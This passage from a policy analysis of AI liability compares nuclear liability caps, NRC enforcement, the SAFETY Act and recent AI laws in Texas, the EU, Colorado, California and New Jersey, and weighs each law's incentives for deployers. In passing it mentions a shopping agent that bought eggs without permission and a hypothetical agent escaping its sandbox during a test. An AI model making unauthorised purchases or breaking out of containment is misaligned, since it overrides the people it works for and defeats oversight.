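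*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that private companies were reluctant to invest in nuclear power in the 1950s. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to change that. In 2024, Congress extended the act for newly licensed reactors to the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a reactor operator's coverage also pays for other companies' liability in a nuclear accident. If a faulty valve releases radiation, victims can sue the valve's maker, but the operator's coverage pays. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so victims can't claim on their home insurance.

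*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes this as strict liability, which is only partly right. Most of the rules for ordinary claims come from state law and may require fault. In 1966, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 89-645*, which added a waiver of defences for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe release of radiation. Under the waiver, the operator can't argue that it took care or that the victim was careless. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decided that even the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify.

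The money for nuclear accident claims comes in two layers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. A 5% surcharge can raise them to $165.9 million each, which brings the total across both layers to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the operators' liability.

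Damage from an accident on the scale of Fukushima would far exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) cites media reports that the 2011 disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The table shows who would pay if a single American reactor caused that much damage.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The site's insurers | $0.5 billion |
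| Second layer | The owners of all 95 reactors | $15.8 billion |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $73.7 billion |

The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three American reactors failed at one site, as three did at Fukushima, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, because every owner would have to contribute three times. That would still leave more than $42 billion uncovered.

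Victims might also wait years for money from the second layer, since no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. A witness told the U.S. Senate in 2002 that an accident might force other reactors to shut down, leaving a company that owned many of them without the revenue to pay.

The scheme has worked well for smaller accidents. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet exhausted the first layer.

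### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because operators avoid part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters say victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue.

The cap may still have a cost despite that revenue, just as an insurer can make money selling flood cover during a dry decade and face large claims later. If each reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of harm, the harm above the cap would average about $70 million a year across the 95 reactors. Victims or taxpayers would bear that cost, and operators would have no reason to take it into account.

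The cap also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion, including a reactor worth $5 billion, and a new safety system would halve the yearly chance of this accident to one in 200,000. The system's value to the company depends on how much the accident would cost it.

| Who is counting the cost | Cost of the accident | Yearly value of the safety system |
|---|---|---|
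| Society as a whole | $95 billion | $475,000 |
| The company, with no cap | $20 billion | $100,000 |
| The company, with the cap | $5.2 billion | $26,000 |

If the system cost $50,000 a year, the company would buy it without the cap but not with it. However, the figure in the second row is well below the one in the first, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Removing the cap would therefore restore only part of the missing incentive. With the cap in place, nearly all of the remaining incentive comes from the risk of losing the reactor. AI deployers have less of this incentive, since an agent can do great damage without destroying anything its owner needs.

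The cap has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, unlike the cap on oil-spill damage. Under the second layer, the owner of the failed reactor would owe $165.9 million, the same as the owner of a reactor that had nothing to do with the accident.

### Inspectors, insurers and other operators

Defenders of the cap reply that other pressures, such as licensing, make up for the lost liability. The NRC can shut a reactor down and spends thousands of hours inspecting each one. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 operating reactors reached the top performance category for 2025. This is the NRC's own measure, so it is weak evidence that licensing fully replaces liability.

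Federal courts disagree about whether an operator that obeys the NRC's rules can still owe damages. In *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.*, two sisters sued over radiation from material stored in Missouri. The federal appeals court there let them rely on state standards of care even if the site had met federal limits. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five other appeals courts that treat federal rules as the only standard, while National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three.

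In those other courts, an operator that meets the federal limit doesn't reduce its liability by lowering radiation doses further. One rule still pushes operators to do so by requiring them to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July to remove that language while keeping the dose limits. Removing it would weaken the argument that licensing replaces liability.

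Insurers could reward care with lower premiums, but they would have little reason to offer even a 5% discount for the safety system in the example unless it also prevented smaller accidents. They pay only the first $500 million of a loss, so the system would save them $2,500 a year on average. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so the discount would be worth $55,000 a year to the company, more than twice what the system saves it under the cap.

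Nuclear operators and the site's insurers would together bear about $21 billion of the accident's cost, including the lost reactor, so the safety system is worth $106,000 a year to them as a group. An association acting for all of them would want it installed, even though the company that owns the reactor would not. Because operators share the second layer of coverage, much of the incentive the owner loses becomes a reason for operators to monitor each other.

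Nuclear plant operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. It sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect each site. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants and so has a direct interest in what the inspections find. Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). American reactors have become safer since 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the inspections alone. Operators had other reasons to inspect one another, since a second meltdown might have turned the public against all of them.

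Japan's experience suggests that unlimited liability may not be enough to make companies careful. Japanese law set no cap on what Fukushima's owner could owe. Yet according to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, Japanese nuclear governance before the disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The owner needed government money to meet the claims, and may have expected that help beforehand. One disaster isn't enough evidence to determine how caps affect care, and the United States has no uncapped reactors to compare with its capped ones.

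### How the NRC treats wilful violations

The cap applies regardless of fault, but the NRC considers fault when it fines companies. It counts a violation as wilful if it involves either deliberate wrongdoing or "careless disregard" for the rules, though officials also consider which of the two it was, how senior the person involved was, and whether anyone gained from the violation.

The NRC handles most violations at operating reactors through a system that rates their risk and doesn't normally lead to fines. It handles wilful violations outside that system. It says it depends on companies being honest, so a false inspection record may matter more than the fault it hides.

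The NRC's enforcement policy, in an edition from about 2015, sets out what a violation of moderate severity would cost.

| Violation | Company found and fixed it | NRC found it, company fixed it promptly | Company found it but fixed it slowly | Neither found nor promptly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not wilful, first in two years | No fine | No fine | Base fine | Base fine |
| Wilful | No fine | Base fine | Base fine | Double fine |

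(Officials can depart from these results. NRC (2026) revised the policy in February, but its published summary of the changes doesn't mention wilfulness.)

A company with a wilful violation therefore gains more from finding it first. If a dishonest technician falsifies records, the company can still avoid a fine by catching the technician and correcting the problem. The policy also rewards monitoring directly, because it can give credit for a problem revealed by an accident if the accident happened during a test meant to find such problems.

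One part of the policy would, on its own, discourage companies from looking for problems, because the NRC won't normally cite a company for failing to report a problem it didn't know about. To offset this, inspectors also ask whether the company should have found the problem sooner.

The NRC's fines are small. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed 12 fines in 2025, totalling $203,400, or about $17,000 each on average. Two involved wilfulness, and none was against a reactor operator. In 2024, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, a technician at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia falsified radiation surveys, and the NRC sent the operator a formal notice but did not fine it.

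A penalty of this size can hardly influence a company that runs a multibillion-dollar reactor. The NRC's policy is to avoid fines that would put a company out of business or make its plant less safe. When the agency wants to stop a company's operations, it issues orders instead, and it can also ban individuals from the industry. Operators probably worry much more about those powers than about fines.

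### Approval for anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, makers of security equipment feared ruinous lawsuits if a product failed to stop an attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security limit their liability, one technology at a time. The law covers software and services as well as equipment.

A seller applies with evidence of how well its technology works and how much insurance it can buy. To decide whether to grant designation, the first level of approval, the department considers whether the technology is effective, whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large liability, and whether the product would stay off the market without protection. It then sets the amount of insurance the seller must carry, but not so high that it would unreasonably distort the product's price. That amount caps the seller's liability, and victims can't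 claim punitive damages. The department also reads the Act as barring lawsuits against the seller's suppliers and customers.

The second level, certification, requires a fuller review of whether the technology is safe and works as intended. If the technology is certified, courts presume that the seller can use the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that built equipment to the government's specifications. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct, not just a careless mistake, when it gave information to the department. The Act has no provision stating that fraud also removes the cap that came with designation.

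Both protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an act of terrorism occurred. If a designated scanner missed a bomb that caused $200 million of damage, and its maker had been required to carry $25 million of insurance, the maker's liability would stop at $25 million. If the scanner were also certified, the maker would probably owe nothing for a flaw in the scanner's design.

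This weakens the maker's reason to improve the scanner, but the case for a cap is stronger here than for reactors. A security product mainly benefits people who never pay for it, and more attacks might succeed if liability kept it off the market. In AI, the closest equivalent to the scanner's maker is a company that sells sandboxes or monitoring tools, not one that deploys agents. In 2015 the department certified a similar product, a security system from the American company FireEye that opens suspicious files in isolated virtual machines.

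The department approved few technologies in the first two years but had approved several hundred by the mid-2010s. The increase shows that sellers value the protection, but not that they invested more, because many might have developed the same products anyway. Testing this would require comparing spending on eligible technologies with spending on similar ones outside the Act, and no such comparison appears to exist.

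Courts have barely tested the protection. In 2017 a gunman killed dozens of people at a music festival in Las Vegas. The festival's security contractor provided services certified under the Act, and the casino company MGM, which owned the venue, sued more than a thousand victims to establish that the Act barred their claims. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

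### Insurance and caps for AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes similar layers for AI catastrophes. AI companies and private insurers would bear the first losses, and the government would cover the rest and could ask the companies for something in return. American law only commits Congress to consider paying for nuclear losses above the cap, though the proposal treats the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme. A firm promise to AI companies would be more generous than the nuclear scheme, and might lead them to take less care.

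The second layer would be harder to copy because there are few leading AI developers. If six of them each pledged $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pledge $2.5 billion. Mutual inspection would also be harder, because an AI developer's controls may reveal how its next model works. Most electricity companies serve different regions, so they lose little by showing each other their plants.

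The law would also have to define what the scheme covers. A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A cyberattack might involve an AI agent, a human hacker and a badly protected victim, and each party's insurer would have a reason to blame the others.

Kierans and colleagues would use a federal certificate to enforce good safety documentation. They see Price-Anderson as evidence that liability caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The SAFETY Act fits that argument better, because a seller chooses whether to apply and gets the cap only after a review, while reactor operators must have a licence and insurance whether or not they want the cap. Kierans and colleagues also draw a stricter rule from nuclear law, under which operators stay liable for harm caused by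 outsiders they failed to keep out. Applied to AI, this rule would make a deployer pay for harm caused by a hacker who took over a poorly secured agent.

Cristian Trout has developed the nuclear comparison in several papers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models carry limited, strict liability for catastrophic incidents and be required to insure against it. For losses too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover developers and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Such fees could restore some of the incentive that a cap removes, if the experts could estimate how better controls change the risk.

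*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, is about when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance gives a company less reason to prevent accidents because the insurer pays for them, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, basing its premium on its own risk, refusing to cover it, or leaving it to pay part of the loss.

Leaving part of the loss with the company can give it a reason to buy controls even if the insurer can't see them. In the earlier example, a sandbox costing 3 cut the yearly chance of a loss of 100 from 20% to 12%. If the deployer had to pay the first 40 of any loss, the sandbox would save it 3.2 a year on average, so it would buy the sandbox. But a start-up that couldn't pay 40 would need an insurer that inspects its controls.

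Trout expects insurers to be most effective against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Those people can't punish the company the way customers can punish it for an unreliable product, and managers tend to dismiss disasters they have never seen. Insurers are less effective when they compete for business by setting prices too low. If three insurers estimate the yearly cost of a developer's accidents at 8, 12 and 16, the one with the lowest estimate will probably win the contract, and the developer will pay too little for its risk. Competing insurers also have less reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use.

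For these reasons, Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally one they own together, and a legal requirement to insure only against catastrophes. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout thinks a requirement to insure against every kind of AI harm would work less well.

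Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) draw on cyber insurance to argue that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Cyber insurance may be a better guide than nuclear power for ordinary deployers, who are numerous and varied. The nuclear model seems to suit a few large developers, if someone with technical knowledge can inspect them.

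### The effect on the three deployers

If an AI law copied Price-Anderson but capped liability at $4 million, the victim of the $10 million break-in would get $4 million from any of the three deployers and lose the other $6 million. If the law also waived defences, the careful deployer would owe as much as the others. Its controls would then save it money only by lowering its premiums or reducing incidents. A cap as large as the nuclear one would not affect this case, because $10 million is far below it.

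A regulator with the NRC's policy would distinguish better between the deployers if the failure broke one of its rules. The careful deployer would pay no fine if it had found and fixed the fault itself. Skipping the required controls might count as careless disregard, which would put the careless deployer in the same category as the malicious deployer. Both could face a double fine, though officials could consider intent and refer the malicious deployer to prosecutors.

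The SAFETY Act would not protect the careful, careless or malicious deployer after an ordinary break-in, because it requires an act of terrorism. If terrorists took over an approved agent, the careful deployer could rely on the agent's approval, and so could the careless one if it had been honest in its application. The malicious deployer would have no protection for an attack it joined, because the Act lets victims sue anyone who knowingly takes part in terrorism.

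## AI laws that set penalties by intent or reward safeguards

Congress could write separate liability rules for reactor operators and makers of bomb scanners because both groups are easy to identify. AI laws have to cover companies as different as a chatbot start-up and a developer of the most advanced models, and lawmakers disagree about how much a company's fault should matter. Texas punishes only companies that intend certain harms. The European Union considers intent when it fines a company, but not when an injured person claims compensation. California debated a bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, then passed it after removing almost all of that protection.

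| Law | What triggers liability | Most a company can owe | Role of intent | Credit for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act, in force since January 2026 | A few banned purposes, such as encouraging suicide | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | Required for liability | A defence for violations found by testing or review; 60 days to fix them |
| EU AI Act, taking effect in stages | Breach of the Act's duties | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Affects the fine | Affects the fine |
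| EU Product Liability Directive, December 2026 | A defective product that harms a person | All covered losses | None | Very little |
| Colorado SB 26-189, January 2027 | Breach of duties on disclosure and records | $20,000 per violation | Relative fault divides liability in discrimination suits | 60 days to fix a violation, where possible |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | Nothing | None | A court may consider an audit |
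| New Jersey A5607, pending | Any injury to a user from a chatbot | The user's full loss, plus $5,000 for each breach of other duties | None | None |

### Texas punishes only bad intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans anyone from deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans companies from building or deploying one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material. If a hiring system rejects more applicants of one race, that alone doesn't prove that its maker intended to discriminate.

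Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and victims can't sue under it. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, document the fix and change its policies to prevent another. If the company doesn't, a court can fine it $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. Continuing violations cost $2,000 to $40,000 a day. Only the daily fine, which could reach $14.6 million in a year, would be more than barely noticeable to a large company.

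The act doesn't penalize carelessness, so a careless company's logs are useful mainly to show that it meant no harm. If the yearly chance of harm is 10% and the logs raise the chance of an accurate verdict from 50% to 90%, they are worth at most $8,000 a year by the earlier formula. They are probably worth less, because the attorney general has to prove intent and would seldom mistake a careless company for a malicious one.

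The act also rewards companies that look for violations. A company isn't liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback, through testing (including deliberate attacks on the system), or by following a state agency's guidelines. The same applies to a violation it discovers through an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. Complying with the framework isn't a defence unless the company also found the violation.

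This defence fits poorly with bans that depend on intent, because a company can hardly discover its own plan. It probably matters most when one employee or team acted without the rest of the company knowing. Unlike the EPA Audit Policy, the defence as written doesn't require the company to fix or report what it found.

Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect Texas's wider investigative powers to matter more to many companies than the law's bans. The attorney general can demand, after a single consumer complaint, that a company describe how it monitors its system once released. The company need only give a "high-level description", so the demand may increase paperwork more than it increases monitoring.

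### European fines that depend on fault and safeguards

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three maximum fines, each the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation, carry fines of up to €35 million or 7%. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving the authorities misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximums would be €1.4 billion, €600 million and €200 million respectively.

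Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure instead. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would owe at most €60,000 for breaching an ordinary duty, even if its agent caused millions of euros in damage. This keeps fines affordable for small companies but gives them little reason to buy expensive controls.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. They also consider its technical and organisational measures, whether it reported its own breach, how well it cooperated, and what it did to limit the harm. Of the AI laws discussed here, Article 99 comes closest to Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime. But it sets no minimum discount for these factors, so a company can't calculate how much a monitoring system would reduce its fine.

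Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under an official code of practice.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act lists intent and negligence only as factors to consider, which suggests that a company could be fined without being at fault. However, the EU's top court ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine a company under the EU's data protection law, which has a similar list of factors, only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Courts may interpret Article 99 the same way.

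The Act also directly requires control infrastructure for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and a human must be able to oversee and stop them. Companies that deploy them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply, and many agents that maintain computer networks would fall outside the high-risk category.

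### European compensation without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. They must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

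Taking care therefore doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove that defence in some cases. It remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply the updates needed for safety. If a hacker exploited a defect, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. These rules give AI developers a reason to keep spending on prevention after they release a product.

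The Directive also lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Ramakrishnan proposed a similar rule for AI developers that can't produce evidence that they took care.

But the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so a manufacturer that never kept logs has nothing to withhold. Another rule partly closes this gap. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, and would want logs to do so.

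Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and not for damage to property used exclusively for work. A company whose network was damaged would have to sue on another legal basis. The Directive makes manufacturers liable, but deployers only if they have substantially modified the product. A separate proposal would have filled some of these gaps by making it easier to sue AI companies for fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

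### Colorado drops its duty of care

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation through testing or review while following a recognised risk framework. The state never enforced the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

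Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and government services. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the bill drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. A company can therefore comply while spending very little on controlling what its system does.

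The new law divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits and voids contracts that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system for something it wasn't intended to do. The rule on contracts could still affect controls, because without it a large deployer might make a small developer pay for the deployer's mistakes, and would then have less reason to watch how it used the system.

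### What survived of California's liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models if they volunteer for private oversight and meet a heightened standard of care. Government would license several private bodies to check whether developers met the standard. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

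Ball wants these bodies to assess whole companies, because models change too quickly for a certificate on each one to mean much. He wants to encourage safeguards such as research on control methods and monitoring for illicit requests, so certification could reward control infrastructure as well as alignment.

The protection would cover only harm from customers' misuse. If a criminal used a certified chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the victim couldn't sue the developer in tort. But the protection wouldn't apply if the developer's own agent broke out of its sandbox during a test, because no customer would have misused it.

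Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows that it started as a bill about occupational therapists' records. Its first AI version went further than Ball's proposal by making certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system, even if a customer had misused the system. The system had to be certified at the time of the injury, so developers would have had a reason to stay certified.

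The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and later versions dropped the presumption too. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added a much weaker clause, which remained in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Under this clause, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

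Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year of a $10 million negligence claim, and the victim would win half the time if the developer had no certificate or audit. The table gives guesses of how each version would change the victim's chances of winning.

| Version of SB 813 | Victim's chance of winning | Developer's expected cost per year | Yearly value of certificate or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
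| No certificate or audit | 50% | $500,000 | – |
| Affirmative defence | 0% | $0 | $500,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Relevant but not conclusive | 45% | $450,000 | $50,000 |

If certification cost $200,000 a year, the developer would buy it under either of the first two versions but not under the final one. Even $50,000 may be too high, since a court could probably have considered an audit without the clause. The law also doesn't make audit reports confidential, so a victim might use a critical one against the developer.

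*SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors. No company has to hire one, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. According to CIO Dive, Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

These laws may make competent auditors easier to find, but they give developers little reason to look for them. SB 315, which Illinois lawmakers passed in 2026, instead requires annual independent audits of advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

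### New Jersey's proposal for liability despite all reasonable care

Unlike a safe harbour, New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for any injury a user suffers from using the chatbot, even if they took "all reasonable care", according to National Law Review. Lawmakers introduced the bill in October 2026, and neither house has passed it. Supporters say it is based on EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text for state legislatures. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) contains almost the same rule, but it went back to the House Rules Committee in March.

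New Jersey's existing product law also imposes strict liability, but the victim must prove a defect, and the maker can defend against some claims by showing that no practical alternative design existed. A5607 doesn't clearly preserve either rule, so a provider might have to pay when a user is injured by carelessly following accurate advice.

The bill would also require providers to assess their chatbots for risks every month and reduce the risks they find. Each breach could bring a $5,000 civil penalty. Users harmed by breaches of the bill's privacy and operational rules could sue for $5,000 per breach or their actual loss, whichever is greater. If one breach harmed 10,000 users, the provider could owe them $50 million even if each had lost only $10. Unlike the data-breach laws that block class actions, this $5,000 minimum would make small losses worth suing over.

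Like any uniform penalty, a rule this strict can discourage monitoring, but A5607 reduces the problem by requiring providers to look for risks and letting users download their own chat logs. If injured users already hold most of the evidence, the provider's monitoring adds less to its legal exposure. The logs don't help with harm they don't show, such as harm from a flaw in how the provider stored the data.

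The bill protects only users. If an agent damaged the network of someone who had never used it, the strict rule wouldn't apply.

### Protection for companies that audit themselves

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour for audits. It would draw on schemes like the EPA Audit Policy, which spare a company some penalties for faults it finds, discloses and corrects.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether it has given an agent access that a regulation forbids. If it has, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out and fine the developer $500,000, and a 5% chance that the agent will cause $1 million of damage for which the developer is liable. In that case, staying ignorant costs the developer $100,000 on average.

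An audit would cost $20,000 and correcting the fault another $40,000. Without protection, there might be a 60% chance that the audit report reached the regulator and led to the fine. The audit and correction would then cost $360,000 on average, including the fine, so the developer would prefer not to commission the audit. If the law waived the fine for faults that the developer disclosed and corrected, the total would fall to $60,000, and the developer would have a reason to commission it.

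The result depends on keeping the developer liable for damage. If the law also excused the developer from paying for accidents, staying ignorant would cost it only $50,000 on average, less than the audit and the repair. A waiver of fines therefore works best when victims can still claim compensation.

### The case for and against safe harbours

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball observes that lawyers have struggled to establish the standard of care for software developers. A certificate could settle that standard in advance, which would reduce the distortions that Calfee and Craswell describe. It would also reward only developers that had done the work to earn it, whereas the Texas act protects developers from its penalties for other people's misuse without requiring any safeguards.

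A safe harbour may also make companies more open. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity as a way to encourage companies to disclose their practices, so that others can deal with problems before an agent causes harm. A developer that no longer worries that its logs will be used against it also has less reason to avoid keeping them.

Some companies will cause harm despite being careful. Haykel mentions a reporter whose shopping agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission, even though its maker, OpenAI, had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Supporters of safe harbours can reasonably question the point of punishing a company for this kind of failure, but compensation is mainly meant to cover losses like the reporter's, not to punish.

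Weak standards are a serious danger when meeting them gives a developer full protection, as under Ohio's defence, because the developer then has no reason to exceed them. There is not yet any agreement on what good control of an AI agent involves. Business groups told California lawmakers that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date better than a statute could. That is probably right, but it depends on those experts being willing to raise standards even if their clients find the higher standards expensive.

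Certifiers have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Enron, for example, paid Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but competition on cost could still favour the least demanding certifier. SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but a developer unhappy with its result could still hire a different certifier the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an independent body to oversee the auditors.

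Brundage and colleagues also rank audits in four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A law that granted full immunity today would therefore rely on auditors whom a dishonest developer might be able to fool. The law could instead give more protection for higher-level audits.

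Victims would bear the losses from any mistakes. Under Ball's proposal, someone defrauded with the help of a certified model could not sue the developer, only the fraudster, who might be bankrupt or untraceable. Haykel discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims without establishing blame. If every developer paid the same amount, a scheme would give none of them a reason to improve their controls. Charging less to developers with better controls would create that incentive, but it would bring back the problem of measuring those controls.

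The case for a safe harbour is therefore stronger for fines and punitive damages than for compensation. SB 813 avoids most of the dangers of a safe harbour, mainly because it offers little protection.

### Working controls and paperwork

The EU AI Act does the most to reward control infrastructure specifically, through its duties for high-risk systems and its fines. The Product Liability Directive and A5607 reward any preventive control that works, because fewer injuries mean fewer claims, but they give a company no credit for buying a control that fails.

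The Texas act rewards testing and review. An adversarial test is more useful than a written policy because it can reveal whether a safeguard works. But the act's bans cover so few harms that companies have little reason to test the controls on what an AI agent can access.

Colorado's new law mostly rewards companies for producing documents, as does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can choose vague promises, which are easier to keep. For example, a framework that commits staff to stopping an agent within 30 minutes of an alarm creates more legal risk than one that promises an "appropriate response".

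SB 813 could reward companies for safeguards that work or just for having policies, depending on the criteria the state sets for auditors. The audits it defines cover a company's internal controls, processes and systems. An auditor could test a sandbox by trying to get an agent out of it, or only check that the company has a policy on sandboxes.

### The effect on the three deployers

The careful deployer whose agent did $10 million of damage to a stranger's network would owe nothing under the Texas act, because it intended no harm. In California, it could offer an audit as evidence of reasonable care, though the court could disagree. If it faced a fine like those in Article 99, its controls and lack of fault would count in its favour. It would owe no fine under Article 101's test.

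The careless deployer would also owe nothing under the Texas act, so anyone suing it would have to use ordinary negligence law. An honest audit would hurt its defence by recording the missing controls. A law with the AI Act's fines would fine it more than the careful deployer, especially if it had ignored a warning or failed to report the break-in, but less than the malicious one.

The Texas act might not cover even the malicious deployer, because the act bans systems that encourage a person to commit a crime, and this deployer used its agent to commit one directly. Prosecutors would then have to rely on hacking law. A fine like those in Article 99 would be higher because the deployer acted on purpose.

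If the victim was a company, it couldn't use the EU's Product Liability Directive against any of the three deployers. It also couldn't use A5607's strict rule, because it was never a user of the agent. It would have to recover its $10 million under ordinary tort law, where the careful deployer would probably owe nothing.

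## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the liability bills that followed

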